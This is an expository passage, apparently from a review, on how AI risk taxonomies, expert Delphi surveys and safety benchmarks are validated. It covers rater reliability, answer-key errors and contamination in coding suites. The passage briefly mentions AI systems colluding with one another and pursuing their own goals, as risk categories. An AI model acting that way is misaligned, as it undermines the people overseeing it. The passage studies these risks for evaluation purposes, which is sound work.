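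The team sorted the risks using best-fit framework synthesis, in which researchers fit their material into an existing classification and change the classification where the material does not fit. They started with a six-area taxonomy of risks from language models, published in 2022 by Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind. When one researcher tried to sort 100 risks into it, many that involved failures of AI systems or attacks on them did not fit, so the team added categories for these. After sorting another 100, they broadened labels that suited only language models and added a category for the welfare of AI systems. Sorting the remaining 577 led them to separate AI systems that pursue their own goals from AI systems that have dangerous capabilities.

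The finished taxonomy has seven domains: discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security; misinformation; malicious actors and misuse; human–computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental harms; and AI system safety, failures and limitations. These divide into 24 subdomains, such as "fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation".

The experts' main job was to find missing documents. The team sent its preliminary collection to the documents' authors and other experts, and asked what it had overlooked. They suggested nine of the first 43 documents and all 22 later additions. Their suggestions could also reveal a missing category indirectly, and this seems to have happened once. The team had 23 subdomains after its three rounds of revision. The 24th, multi-agent risks, covers harms that arise when AI systems interact, for example by colluding. It is the subject of a 2025 paper that the team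 found through the consultation.

The consultation could not show whether the team had drawn the categories well. Slattery and colleagues do not report asking outside experts to rate the 24 subdomains, although all the co-authors commented on a late draft. According to VentureBeat's *MIT releases comprehensive database of AI risks*, the team planned to ask experts to "review our risks and identify omissions" in a later phase.

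The method also misses any risk that the existing literature as a whole overlooks. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge this and note that most of their sources neither define "risk" nor review earlier research systematically. The sources are also not independent of each other. Weidinger was lead author of three of the 65, including the one that supplied the starting categories. Still, the combined list is much broader than its sources. No document covered more than 19 of the 24 subdomains, and the average was eight.

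The team placed 87 per cent of the 1,612 risks in the taxonomy. That figure somewhat overstates how well the taxonomy fits, because the team had revised the categories to fit the first 777 risks. The risks from later documents were a fairer test, and the taxonomy did quite well on them if multi-agent risks were the only addition it needed.

### Scores for agreement on content

Test developers have standard ways to summarise what experts think of a list's contents. In 1975 the psychologist C. H. Lawshe proposed asking each panel member whether an item is essential, useful but not essential, or unnecessary. His content validity ratio is

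(n_e − N/2) / (N/2)

where N is the number of experts and n_e is the number who call the item essential. The ratio is 1 if they all do, 0 if exactly half do and −1 if nobody does. If nine out of ten experts call an item essential, the ratio is (9 − 5) / 5, or 0.8.

The content validity index, which is common in nursing research, uses ratings of relevance from 1 to 4. An item's index is the share of experts who give it a 3 or a 4, so nine out of ten gives 0.9. Averaging the items' scores gives an index for the whole list. Small panels can reach a high score by luck, so researchers often correct for chance:

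k* = (I − p) / (1 − p), where p = C(N, A) × 0.5ᴺ

Here I is the item's index, A is the number of experts who call the item relevant, and C(N, A) is the number of ways to choose A experts out of N. If two of three experts call the item relevant, I is 0.67 and p is 0.375, so the corrected score is 0.47. If nine of ten do, I is 0.90 and p is about 0.01, so the corrected score is still 0.90.

This correction assumes that an expert rating by chance is equally likely to call an item relevant or not. But reviewers tend to approve of items that sound sensible, as the MAS-AI workshops showed. If each expert called nine out of ten plausible categories relevant regardless of merit, the list would average about 0.9, and with ten experts the correction would lower that average by almost nothing.

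A bigger problem, which the MAS-AI questionnaire shared, is that experts cannot rate an item that is not on the list. If every expert rates all 24 categories on a list as relevant, the index is 1.0, and it is still 1.0 after someone deletes half of them. Organisers commonly delete the items with the lowest ratings, which raises the average even when it leaves a gap. To find a missing category, the organiser has to ask for one, preferably by having experts write their own lists before they see the official one, because it is hard to think of a 25th category after reading 24. Even then, the panel can only report risks that someone on it has thought of.

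### The 2026 Delphi study

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked experts which of the 24 risks were most severe, who was most vulnerable to them and who was responsible for dealing with them. All five members of the core team had also worked on the repository. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant role or three substantial research contributions. The 272 participants came from 37 countries, but 79 per cent of those who gave a region were in Europe or North America. Some had nominated themselves. The team invited 826 people through channels it could track, and 163 of them completed the survey.

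The first round was in September 2025. In the October and November rounds, participants saw the distribution of everyone's ratings, along with anonymous comments and summaries of them, and could revise their answers. Two hundred and fourteen participants finished all three rounds. They rated only the risks in which they claimed expertise, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

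For severity, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to September 2030. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or the global collapse of democracy. Experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments add no new measures aimed at AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address them. The five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual were:

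| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5), business as usual | Average chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Average chance of catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
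| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

Under business as usual, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. With mitigations, five were still above 10 per cent: the three in the table, environmental harm (12 per cent) and inequality and unemployment (11 per cent). None of the 24 fell below 5 per cent. Average severity dropped by 0.36 to 0.53 points.

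The severity ranking is uncertain because the top five risks are within 0.05 points of one another and different groups of experts rated different risks. When all the participants chose up to three risks that worried them most, no more than 27 per cent chose any one risk. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth on that question but 20th for severity.

Saeri and colleagues applied a consensus rule only to the ratings of vulnerability and responsibility, which used a five-point scale. At least 90 per cent of ratings had to be within one point of the median. According to the main text, more than 60 per cent also had to be exactly on the median, but the supplement gives this threshold as 50 per cent. For severity, they reported averages without a consensus rule, and they say experts differed sharply over how likely catastrophe was. Their figure of a 21 per cent chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities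 is therefore not a consensus estimate.

The panel reached consensus on 81 per cent of the combinations of actor and risk with a median of "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14 per cent of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". The researchers conclude that experts agree most about who is highly vulnerable. The rule itself may explain part of this difference. A median of 5 requires at least half the ratings to be 5, so an item at the top of the scale already comes close to meeting the requirement for ratings on the median. If 30 per cent of experts choose 2, 40 per cent choose 3 and 30 per cent choose 4, they are all within a point of the median and the item still fails. (The 90 per cent requirement is harder to meet at the top, where only ratings of 4 and 5 count.)

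### What the panel did not judge

The study provides little evidence that the categories are right, because the researchers supplied them. They chose the taxonomy because they considered it the most comprehensive available, and their supplement describes it as designed to be mutually exclusive and collectively exhaustive. But Slattery and colleagues say the domains are not mutually exclusive, and the Delphi paper acknowledges that an AI system helping someone make a bioweapon could fit both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". Those two risks have almost identical estimates, and experts may well have had some of the same catastrophes in mind for both.

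A category's breadth also affects its ranking. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers everything from a state's autonomous weapons programme to a lone hacker. A category that includes more routes to catastrophe will tend to get a higher probability, so if this one were split into three, each part would probably rank lower than the whole does now, even though the risk would be the same.

The panel gave AI welfare low ratings, but experts explained in written comments that they had struggled to apply the severity scale, which had no place for harm to AI systems. This problem would not have been visible from the ratings alone. Saeri and colleagues left the topic out of their main charts and warn readers not to conclude that experts think it unimportant.

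The study also doesn't show that the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that events given a 10 per cent chance happen about 10 per cent of the time. Saeri and colleagues say in a footnote that the figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". A heading in the team's public summary, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, omits that qualification and states that 18 of 24 risk domains "carry" at least a 10 per cent probability of catastrophe, though the sentence below it attributes this to the experts. Both documents note that a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe over five years would be intolerable under many risk-management systems. Applying those systems requires an estimate of the risk itself, and an average of opinions may be a poor one. The 95 per cent intervals don't show how good the estimate is, because they describe uncertainty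 about the panel's average and would be just as narrow if all the experts shared the same error.

The experts may share the same errors. Saeri and colleagues note that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than their peers, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters. The rounds of feedback also reduced the effective number of independent opinions. For example, third-round participants read in an AI-generated summary of comments on AI systems with their own goals that "skepticism dominates" about mitigations.

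Some experts also seem to have answered different questions. One commented that scams already cost Australia about $10 billion a year, and that global losses were far above "the catastrophic $20B level". The threshold was $100 billion, so this expert had apparently spread it over five years and was adding up ordinary losses. Under that reading, false information could cause a "catastrophe" without any single disaster. Another expert asked whether to count all the harm an AI system does or only the harm beyond what would happen without it. Nobody could check an average of these answers, even in 2030, because it is unclear what would count as the event.

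Finally, the study does not show that mitigations work. The researchers did not ask which measures would be effective, and they kept the description of the second scenario brief, accepting that experts might imagine different policies. The average chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5 to 12 per cent, but this fall cannot be attributed to any particular law or safeguard. The researchers also almost guaranteed some reduction by telling experts to assume that the efforts were cost-effective. Severity fell by a statistically significant amount for all 24 risks. This is good evidence that experts expect sensible efforts to help, but it would take an audit or an experiment to show whether any real effort does.

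### Disagreements about facts and about values

Saeri and colleagues describe disagreement about vulnerability as largely empirical and disagreement about responsibility as largely normative. Researchers could make progress on whether hospitals are more exposed than banks to faulty AI systems by counting failures in both. But whether a company that rents out computing power should answer for what its customers do with it depends on how responsibility ought to be shared. One expert compared AI to a knife and thought users should bear more of the responsibility for discrimination than developers of general-purpose AI. Another thought infrastructure providers bear a good deal of it, because they decide which models and bias checks to offer and at what price.

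The survey made these disputes harder to untangle by asking for a single rating of responsibility, which it defined as a mixture of obligation, capability and causal influence. Capability and causal influence are mostly matters of fact, but two experts could agree on everything a cloud company can do and still give it a 2 and a 4 because they disagree about what it owes the public. Separate ratings would have shown which disagreements more evidence could settle.

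The severity scale contains value judgements too. It puts a million deaths and a $100 billion loss at the same threshold, which works out to $100,000 per death, a small fraction of the value that American regulators usually place on preventing one. The researchers acknowledge that the thresholds for different kinds of harm may not be equivalent. Experts who agreed completely about what would happen could still disagree about which risks were most severe if they weighed deaths, money and democracy differently.

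Experts' agreement on a factual question can be evidence for their answer because the facts may have shaped their opinions, but no observation could show who ought to pay for a harm. Unanimity on that question shows what the panel values, and a panel drawn from different countries or professions, or from people whom AI has harmed, might agree on a different answer. The panel's arguments may still be good, but readers have to judge them on their merits.

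### Testing a taxonomy on real incidents

A single person coded each risk in the repository, so it provides no evidence that people using the taxonomy separately would choose the same categories. MIT has since run a small pilot test for its AI Incident Tracker, which uses language models to classify reports of harm from a public database. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports that two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research separately classified ten incidents. They used the repository's domains, subdomains and causes, the risk levels in the European Union's AI Act, and a severity scale for ten types of harm.

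The two reviewers' agreement on severity was 0.31, measured with a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. This is conventionally described as only "fair". Their agreement on the AI Act's risk levels was 0.56, or "moderate". The severity result matters for the Delphi study because that study's scale also covered ten areas of harm. The Delphi panel was rating harm that might happen by 2030, whereas the two reviewers had reports of harm that had already happened.

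MIT then compared eight language models' labels with those the two reviewers had agreed on after discussion. Four of the models did worse than chance on the AI Act's risk levels. After the researchers clarified the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human level of agreement on all five classifications. Human agreement on severity was very low, which makes this result less impressive. Negotiated labels are also usually easier to match than either person's first opinion. The researchers had improved the instructions using the same ten incidents, so they plan to set aside some human-reviewed incidents for a later check.

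Ten incidents are too few to settle how reliable the 24 subdomains are, since a single changed label moves the rate of exact matches by ten percentage points. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) got better results in a much larger study, *Whose Risks Count?*, which used the subdomains to classify 9,001 incidents. Two Claude models separately coded a tenth of them and agreed on the type of risk with a kappa of 0.88 to 0.90. On 100 incidents, the main model's agreement with a human coder was 0.92, though this figure pools the type of risk with other labels, such as who suffered the harm. The human comparison is more valuable because two models from the same company may share misunderstandings. The coders also had a detailed codebook, so the results support the taxonomy together with those instructions.

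Good practice is to measure agreement between coders before they discuss their differences, and to report when it is poor. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, measured agreement this way on 150 of them. Agreement on how the AI systems had failed was below the conventional standard of 0.80, so the researchers called every finding that relied on those codes provisional.

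To find out whether the categories cover everything, researchers need to try the taxonomy on new incidents and count how many do not fit, because reliable coding would not show this. The MIT pilot couldn't test coverage because the researchers had deliberately picked at least one incident from each domain. Allmendinger and colleagues found 22 of the 24 types among the 1,901 incidents they analysed most closely, so most of the categories are in use. An empty category may still be worth keeping if it describes a harm that hasn't happened yet. A coder who has to choose one of 24 labels will make every incident fit, so a test of coverage needs a "none of these" option and a record of how often coders choose it. It should also allow for overlap by letting an incident have several labels, as *RiskNet* (2026) does with news incidents.

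Incidents can also show where experts' attention has been misplaced. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) compared the risks in the MIT repository and in developers' own documentation with recorded incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues summarise the result as showing that developers and researchers pay little attention to fraud and manipulation. The repository has a category for these risks, so the comparison doesn't reveal a gap in its list here, but how often a risk appears in the literature is a poor guide to how often it causes harm.

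Many different lists could pass such tests. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) describes a list with nine categories and 69 subcategories. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) reports that the developers of several taxonomies applied them to between 39 and about 100 incidents, while others relied on literature reviews or expert workshops. The best number of categories depends on how people want to use them.

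The number of categories can affect a study's results. Allmendinger and colleagues checked whether companies had warned investors about the kinds of harm their AI systems went on to cause. With the 24 subdomains, half of the 1,901 incidents were of a type that the company had disclosed neither before the incident nor in its next regular filing. The share fell to 42 per cent with the seven broader domains, and to 26 per cent when any mention of harm from AI counted. The researchers preferred the 24 subdomains because, with broader categories, a warning about inaccurate chatbots would count as disclosure of damage to the whole information ecosystem. In a sample of 94 incidents that they had matched to a company's earlier warning, two coders agreed in 89 cases that the warning described the harm that occurred.

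This shows that the taxonomy is useful for research, but not that it helps anyone prevent harm. To test that more directly, researchers could give risk managers descriptions of AI products as they were at launch, and give a randomly chosen half of the managers the taxonomy as well. Both groups would list the harms they expected and the precautions they would take. The researchers would compare these lists with the incidents reported over the following two years. If the managers with the taxonomy anticipated more of the real harms without too many false alarms, and chose precautions that would have helped, users would have a reason to trust the taxonomy that did not depend on anyone's opinion of it.

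## Expert-written and expert-checked evaluation suites

A risk manager can use a taxonomy to decide which dangers to look for, but needs a test to find out whether a particular model poses any of them. Evaluation suites provide such tests, and their scores increasingly matter in law. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) expect benchmarks to be fundamental to how the European Union's AI Act identifies general-purpose models with systemic risks.

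Experts often write a suite's questions, review one another's questions, and either mark the answers or approve a rule for marking them.

### Wrong answers in an expert-written exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI designed to be the final academic exam of its kind. Specialists in dozens of subjects wrote questions with short, checkable answers. The organisers tried each question on leading models and rejected it if the models answered correctly. Several reviewers with graduate training gave feedback on the remaining questions, then the organisers and expert reviewers chose which to accept. The finished exam had 2,500 questions.

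According to Phan and colleagues, a high score "would suggest expert-level capabilities on closed-ended academic questions". The claim is modest because it does not cover original research or laboratory work, but it holds only if the official answers are right.

FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching the scientific literature, used one of its agents and independent specialists to check the answers to 321 chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research directly contradicted about 30 per cent of the official answers and supported about 50 per cent. The other 20 per cent depended on how people interpreted the question. Scale AI later checked the answers itself and put the error rate at 18 per cent, or 25 per cent under a rule closer to FutureHouse's. None of these figures applies to the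 exam's mathematics questions, where errors may be more or less common.

The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy in full, which largely explains why they missed these errors. Their approval meant that a question looked sound and difficult, so it established face validity for that question.

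Rejecting the questions that models could answer also made the reviewers' job harder. Suppose that 5 per cent of submitted questions have a wrong official answer, that models correctly answer 70 per cent of the sound questions, and that they never happen to give one of the wrong official answers. Rejecting every question that the models "get right" then removes 70 per cent of the sound questions and none of the faulty ones. The faulty share of what remains is

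0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.30) = 15 per cent

If the models can answer 90 per cent of the sound questions, the faulty share rises to 34 per cent. These numbers are invented, but the faulty share rises whenever a test's makers keep only the questions that models fail. As models improve, a larger share of their apparent failures will come from mistakes in the answer key.

If 30 per cent of the official answers are wrong, a specialist who answered every question correctly would score about 70 per cent. A model could score higher only by matching some of the wrong official answers.

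### Coding problems that reject correct solutions

SWE-bench Verified had a more thorough review. The original SWE-bench, from 2023, uses real bug reports from 12 open-source software projects. A model receives a report and the project's code, and hidden tests check whether its fix works. Some of those tests rejected good fixes, so in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, with three independently checking each one. OpenAI kept 500 for SWE-bench Verified, which AI companies then widely used to show how well their models could program.

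OpenAI stopped recommending its own suite in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). It had audited 138 of the suite's 500 problems, chosen because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any that they flagged. The reviewers found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4 per cent). Those 82 make up 16 per cent of the whole suite, and the true share of flawed problems could be higher because the audit did not cover the rest.

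In 35.5 per cent of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct fix did not need. For example, one set of tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the bug report, so a programmer who fixed the bug but chose another name would fail. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for things the description left out. One description covered a single bug, but the tests required fixes for three.

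These flaws are easy to miss because the original programmer's fix passes all the tests. To notice that a test is too strict, a reviewer has to think of a different correct solution and realise that it would fail. The auditors in 2026 also had a strong model's repeated failures to show them where to look, which the earlier reviewers lacked.

OpenAI also found that all the leading models it tested could reproduce the original fix, or the exact wording of the problem, for at least some tasks. They had probably seen this public material during training, a problem that no reviewer could have detected by reading the questions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter that the problem statement did not ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it knew about the parameter from the software's later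 release notes.

The best score on the suite had risen from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months. But a model that solved every sound problem and none of the 82 faulty ones would score at most 83.6 per cent, which left little room for genuine improvement. OpenAI concluded that further gains increasingly reflected how much of the test a model had already seen.

OpenAI recommended another suite, SWE-Bench Pro, in which it had found less evidence of memorisation. It later retracted that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the 731 tasks in the public part of the suite as suspicious. Five engineers examined each flagged task, and they identified 249 as broken, or 34 per cent of the 731. A separate review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, identified 200, or 27 per cent.

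The best models passed 80.3 per cent of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks. If about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken, the models must have passed many of those too, because passing every sound task would have given a score of only about 70 per cent. Some broken tasks had tests so thin that an incomplete fix could pass. Flawed tasks can therefore make a model look more or less capable than it is, and adding back the tasks that models could not have passed is not enough to correct a score.

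### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

A computer can mark a short answer or run a program, but many safety tests require someone to judge whether a response was appropriate. Experts may disagree even when they follow the same instructions.

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 responses from four language models. The researchers wrote the prompts themselves to represent users with problems such as psychosis, suicidal thoughts and attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). After practising together for 90 minutes, the psychiatrists each rated every response from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written it.

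The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, or ICC. This is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the responses themselves:

ICC = V(responses) / (V(responses) + V(raters) + V(residual))

V(responses) is the variance due to real differences between responses, V(raters) is the variance due to some raters being stricter than others, and V(residual) is the remaining variance. If the raters all agreed on the mark for each response, and the marks differed between responses, the ICC would be 1. Jafari and colleagues use the convention that an ICC below 0.40 is poor and one of 0.75 or more is excellent.

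The table gives their results for one psychiatrist and for the average of all three. The last column applies the Spearman–Brown formula, which predicts how reliability rises as researchers average more raters:

R = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the reliability of a single rater, k is the number of raters and R is the reliability of their average. Solving for k gives the number needed to reach a chosen reliability:

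k = R(1 − ρ) / (ρ(1 − R))

| Factor | One rater | Average of three | Raters needed for 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and ethical disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | 42 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | 21 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | 18 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 16 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 | 16 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 12 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 | 11 |
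| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 10 |

For boundaries, which concerns how clearly a response explains an AI system's limits, the calculation is 0.8 × 0.913 / (0.087 × 0.2), or about 42 raters, which is more psychiatrists than most safety-test budgets could cover.

ICC can be low even when raters nearly agree, because if the responses are all about equally good, small disagreements account for most of the variation in ratings. Jafari and colleagues therefore also measured how far the ratings for each response were from their average. In their abstract, they name suicide and self-harm as the areas of greatest disagreement. The average distance was 0.598 points for responses that risked supporting suicidal thoughts and 0.566 for those that risked supporting self-harm, compared with 0.461 for ADHD. It was slightly higher, at 0.602, for responses that risked reinforcing hallucinations. The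 gap between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant but small on a five-point scale. There is better support for the finding that reliability was poor on every factor, including the two that concern harm.

The eight factors also gave less information than they seemed to. The psychiatrists' ratings for the severity and likelihood of harm had a correlation of 0.914, so both ratings probably reflected a single overall impression of risk.

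### Why more raters would not settle it

The Spearman–Brown formula assumes that raters are interchangeable and their errors independent, so averaging cancels the errors out. But the psychiatrists' largest disagreement was about what a good response should do. Expert C gave high marks for boundaries only if the response reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Expert A was satisfied if a response did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Expert C gave 92 per cent of the responses a 2, including 163 of the 170 that Expert A gave a 4.

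Expert A's average mark for boundaries was 3.8 and Expert C's was 2.1. If three-quarters of a panel marked like A and the rest like C, the panel's average would be about 3.4. With those proportions reversed, it would be about 2.5. If the pass mark were 3, a typical response could pass or fail depending on whom the organisers recruited. Hiring 42 psychiatrists would give a precise estimate of average opinion in the group they came from, but it would not show which standard is right.

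Adjusting for strictness would not help much either. It can correct for a rater who marks everything one point too low, but Expert C gave nearly every response the same mark, so C's adjusted marks would still hardly distinguish one response from another.

The organisers could instead write C's standard, or A's, into the instructions. Agreement would probably rise sharply, because checking for a disclaimer is easy, but someone would still have to choose the standard. That choice depends partly on evidence nobody in the study had, such as whether disclaimers help distressed people or drive them away. Expert B told the researchers, "There's no blood test for a good response." A trial that followed users over time could replace some opinion with evidence, although people might still weigh the benefits and harms differently.

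Jafari and colleagues doubt that longer training would have helped, because they think it could push experts towards conformity, but their study cannot rule out a benefit. The study included only three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States, so it cannot show how common each standard is in the profession. Nobody rated the same response twice, so the researchers do not know how consistent each psychiatrist was. They recommend reporting reliability for every factor, keeping ratings from different clinical approaches separate, and treating strong disagreement as a reason for more caution when a model is in use.

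### A marking rule can change the result

Most large safety suites use a language model as the judge and give it written instructions. The judge can apply a rule to thousands of responses, but the suite's designers still have to choose the rule. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) measures how much that choice matters.

Khan and Hadfield-Menell took five suites that test whether models comply with harmful requests, all of which draw their categories of harm from AI companies' usage policies. They separated each suite's questions from its scoring method, then applied every scoring method to every set of questions. They tested 13 openly available models and scored the same responses with all five methods, so any difference between two scores for the same model and questions came from the scoring method.

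The ForbiddenQuestions suite rated 97 per cent of responses to its own questions as unsafe. JailbreakBench's method rated about 12 per cent of the same responses as unsafe. ForbiddenQuestions counts a response as unsafe if it answers the question to some degree, while JailbreakBench requires specific harmful details. A reviewer may find both rules reasonable, but they support very different claims about a model.

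Across the five suites, changing the scoring method altered a model's unsafe rate more (median standard deviation 0.155) than changing the questions did (0.099). This was true for eight of the 13 models, and the researchers call the result suggestive because their sample was small. Rankings were stable at the top and bottom, but one model adapted for finance moved nine places. A regulator could easily identify the worst models with any of the more discriminating methods, but switching suites might change its decision about a borderline model.

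### What benchmark designers do and do not check

A test can have correct answers and consistent marking and still measure the wrong thing. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the largest review of this problem in language-model testing covered here. For the review, 29 experts examined 445 benchmarks from papers published at leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences from 2018 to 2024. Almost all had a weakness in how they defined their subject, chose tasks, scored answers or drew conclusions.

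About 78 per cent of the papers defined what they were trying to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16 per cent of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so readers often could not tell whether a small lead was due to chance. Just over half presented any evidence of construct validity, and the reviewers counted even modest evidence, such as a suggestion in the paper that its design better captured what users want.

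A good question for people can be a poor one for models. Bean and colleagues give the example of the AIME, an American mathematics competition that does not allow calculators, so its writers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy. Language models can struggle with larger numbers, and a test built only from AIME questions would not reveal this. A mathematician could correctly approve every question without noticing that the test misses this weakness.

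The review itself relies on expert judgement. To measure how reliable that judgement was, two reviewers separately examined 46 of the papers. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The percentages are therefore approximate, particularly for matters of judgement such as whether a definition is contested.

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81 per cent tested only known risks with fixed triggers. Just two tested for kinds of failure that nobody had anticipated. Only 34 per cent of the benchmarks' authors specified which risks their tests left out. Specifying these omissions would be an easy improvement, and subject experts are well placed to help.

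Yu and colleagues also found that 79 per cent of the 210 benchmarks relied mainly or entirely on the proportion of responses that passed or failed. Such scores give a trivial failure the same weight as a catastrophic one. Only 36 benchmarks distinguished levels of severity, and 14 of those justified the levels by citing a source such as earlier research or an industry standard.

A pass rate also does not show how often a model will fail in practice. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying a model's failure rate by how common each kind of request is in real conversations. They apply this to Claude 3 Haiku, which refused 97.8 per cent of test requests about self-harm and 84.8 per cent of those for sexual content. Sexual requests were over a hundred times more common than self-harm requests in their sample of real conversations. By their formula, the model would comply with an unsafe sexual request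 about once in 110 conversations, and with one about self-harm about once in 90,000. (Their table gives a lower rate for sexual content, which is inconsistent with the figures beside it.) The estimate is rough because test requests may be harder or easier to refuse than real ones, and it does not measure how much harm each failure would do.

### Tests with the same name

Researchers have recently looked for convergent and discriminant evidence on a large scale by comparing how different AI benchmarks rank the same models.

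Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. They grouped the benchmarks by the quality each was meant to measure, such as reasoning, bias or refusal. They dropped eight benchmarks because the models' scores were too close together or because of formatting problems. They then compared how the remaining benchmarks ranked the models.

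Capability benchmarks with the same label generally ranked models in similar orders, but those with different labels often did so just as closely. The results therefore gave little reason to think that "reasoning" and "knowledge" benchmarks measured separate things. Among safety benchmarks labelled as testing bias, refusal or the detection of unsafe content, rankings within the same group were often only weakly correlated, and some pairs ranked models in nearly unrelated or even opposite orders.

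Two benchmarks were more likely to agree if they shared a subject label (coefficient 0.138), but sharing a format had about twice the effect (0.275). The formats were multiple choice, free text marked against an exact answer, and free text marked by a language model. An expert who reviewed only the questions could not have predicted how much the format would affect the results.

The bias benchmark BBQ illustrates how a test can measure something other than what it is labeled as measuring. It includes questions about ambiguous situations, such as which of two people is strong when a man and a woman often go to the gym together. The correct answer is that there is no way to know. A model might choose the man because of a stereotype or careless reading. BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks, by an average of 0.15.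 Companies that release commercial models often report no other bias test.

Weak agreement between tests does not prove that they are bad, because they may measure separate problems. Bias against women in hiring decisions and racial slurs in generated text, for example, could each deserve their own test. In that case, the mistake would be to give both scores the same name or to assume that a good result on one predicts a good result on the other.

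Khan and Hadfield-Menell found that the problem depends on the type of harm. For each of ten categories, they measured how closely different suites agreed on the ranking of models, and how closely that category's rankings matched those for other categories within the same suite. For fraud, agreement between suites was slightly higher, with an average correlation of 0.84, compared with 0.81 between categories. For privacy, the figures were 0.29 and 0.69, so a model's rank depended more on which suite was used than on whether the questions were about privacy. Results for hate and political campaigning were similar to those for privacy. It may be easier for designers to agree on what helping a fraudster involves than on when a discussion of surveillance invades someone's privacy.

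### Looking for a tendency to refuse

A suite can also combine several qualities in one score. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) checked whether a single underlying tendency to refuse harmful requests could explain the results. They followed Borsboom's view that an attribute has to exist before a test can measure it. They thought this tendency was a good candidate for a real construct because developers deliberately train models to refuse.

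They used data from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard run by researchers at Stanford University. Four of its five datasets seemed relevant, but on three of those four, almost every model passed almost every item. Those three could no longer distinguish between the models, however good their questions were. This problem is common. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites an analysis that found the top models' scores bunched together (high or very high saturation) in 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks.

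The fourth dataset, HarmBench, still had enough variation. Stewart and colleagues analysed 81 models' results on 398 of its items. They hid a fifth of the results and tried to predict them from the rest. A statistical model with a single underlying tendency predicted the hidden results less well than one with separate tendencies for direct requests, requests within a longer scenario, and requests for copyrighted text. The average prediction penalty (lower is better) was 0.322 for the best single-tendency model and 0.258 for the three-tendency model.

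A model can fail a copyright item only if it has memorised the protected text, so a high score on these items may reflect poor memory rather than a tendency to refuse. A lawyer could reasonably approve them as examples of harm, and a chemist could approve the items on chemical weapons, but neither would know that averaging the two sets of items mixes two different explanations for the score.

The mixture also affects comparisons between companies. Stewart and colleagues matched OpenAI and Anthropic models on their estimated overall tendency to refuse, and 13 items still produced different results for the two companies. When they matched the models on each of the three types of request separately, only one item did. The overall score probably hid differences in which types of request each company's models were good at refusing, although the small number of models makes this uncertain.

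The researchers do not claim that there are exactly three tendencies, since a version with seven predicted the results about equally well. Language models judged the responses, and different judges might have produced a different pattern. But a version with only one tendency predicted the results less well even after the researchers removed the copyright items, so those items do not fully explain its worse performance.

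### Safetywashing

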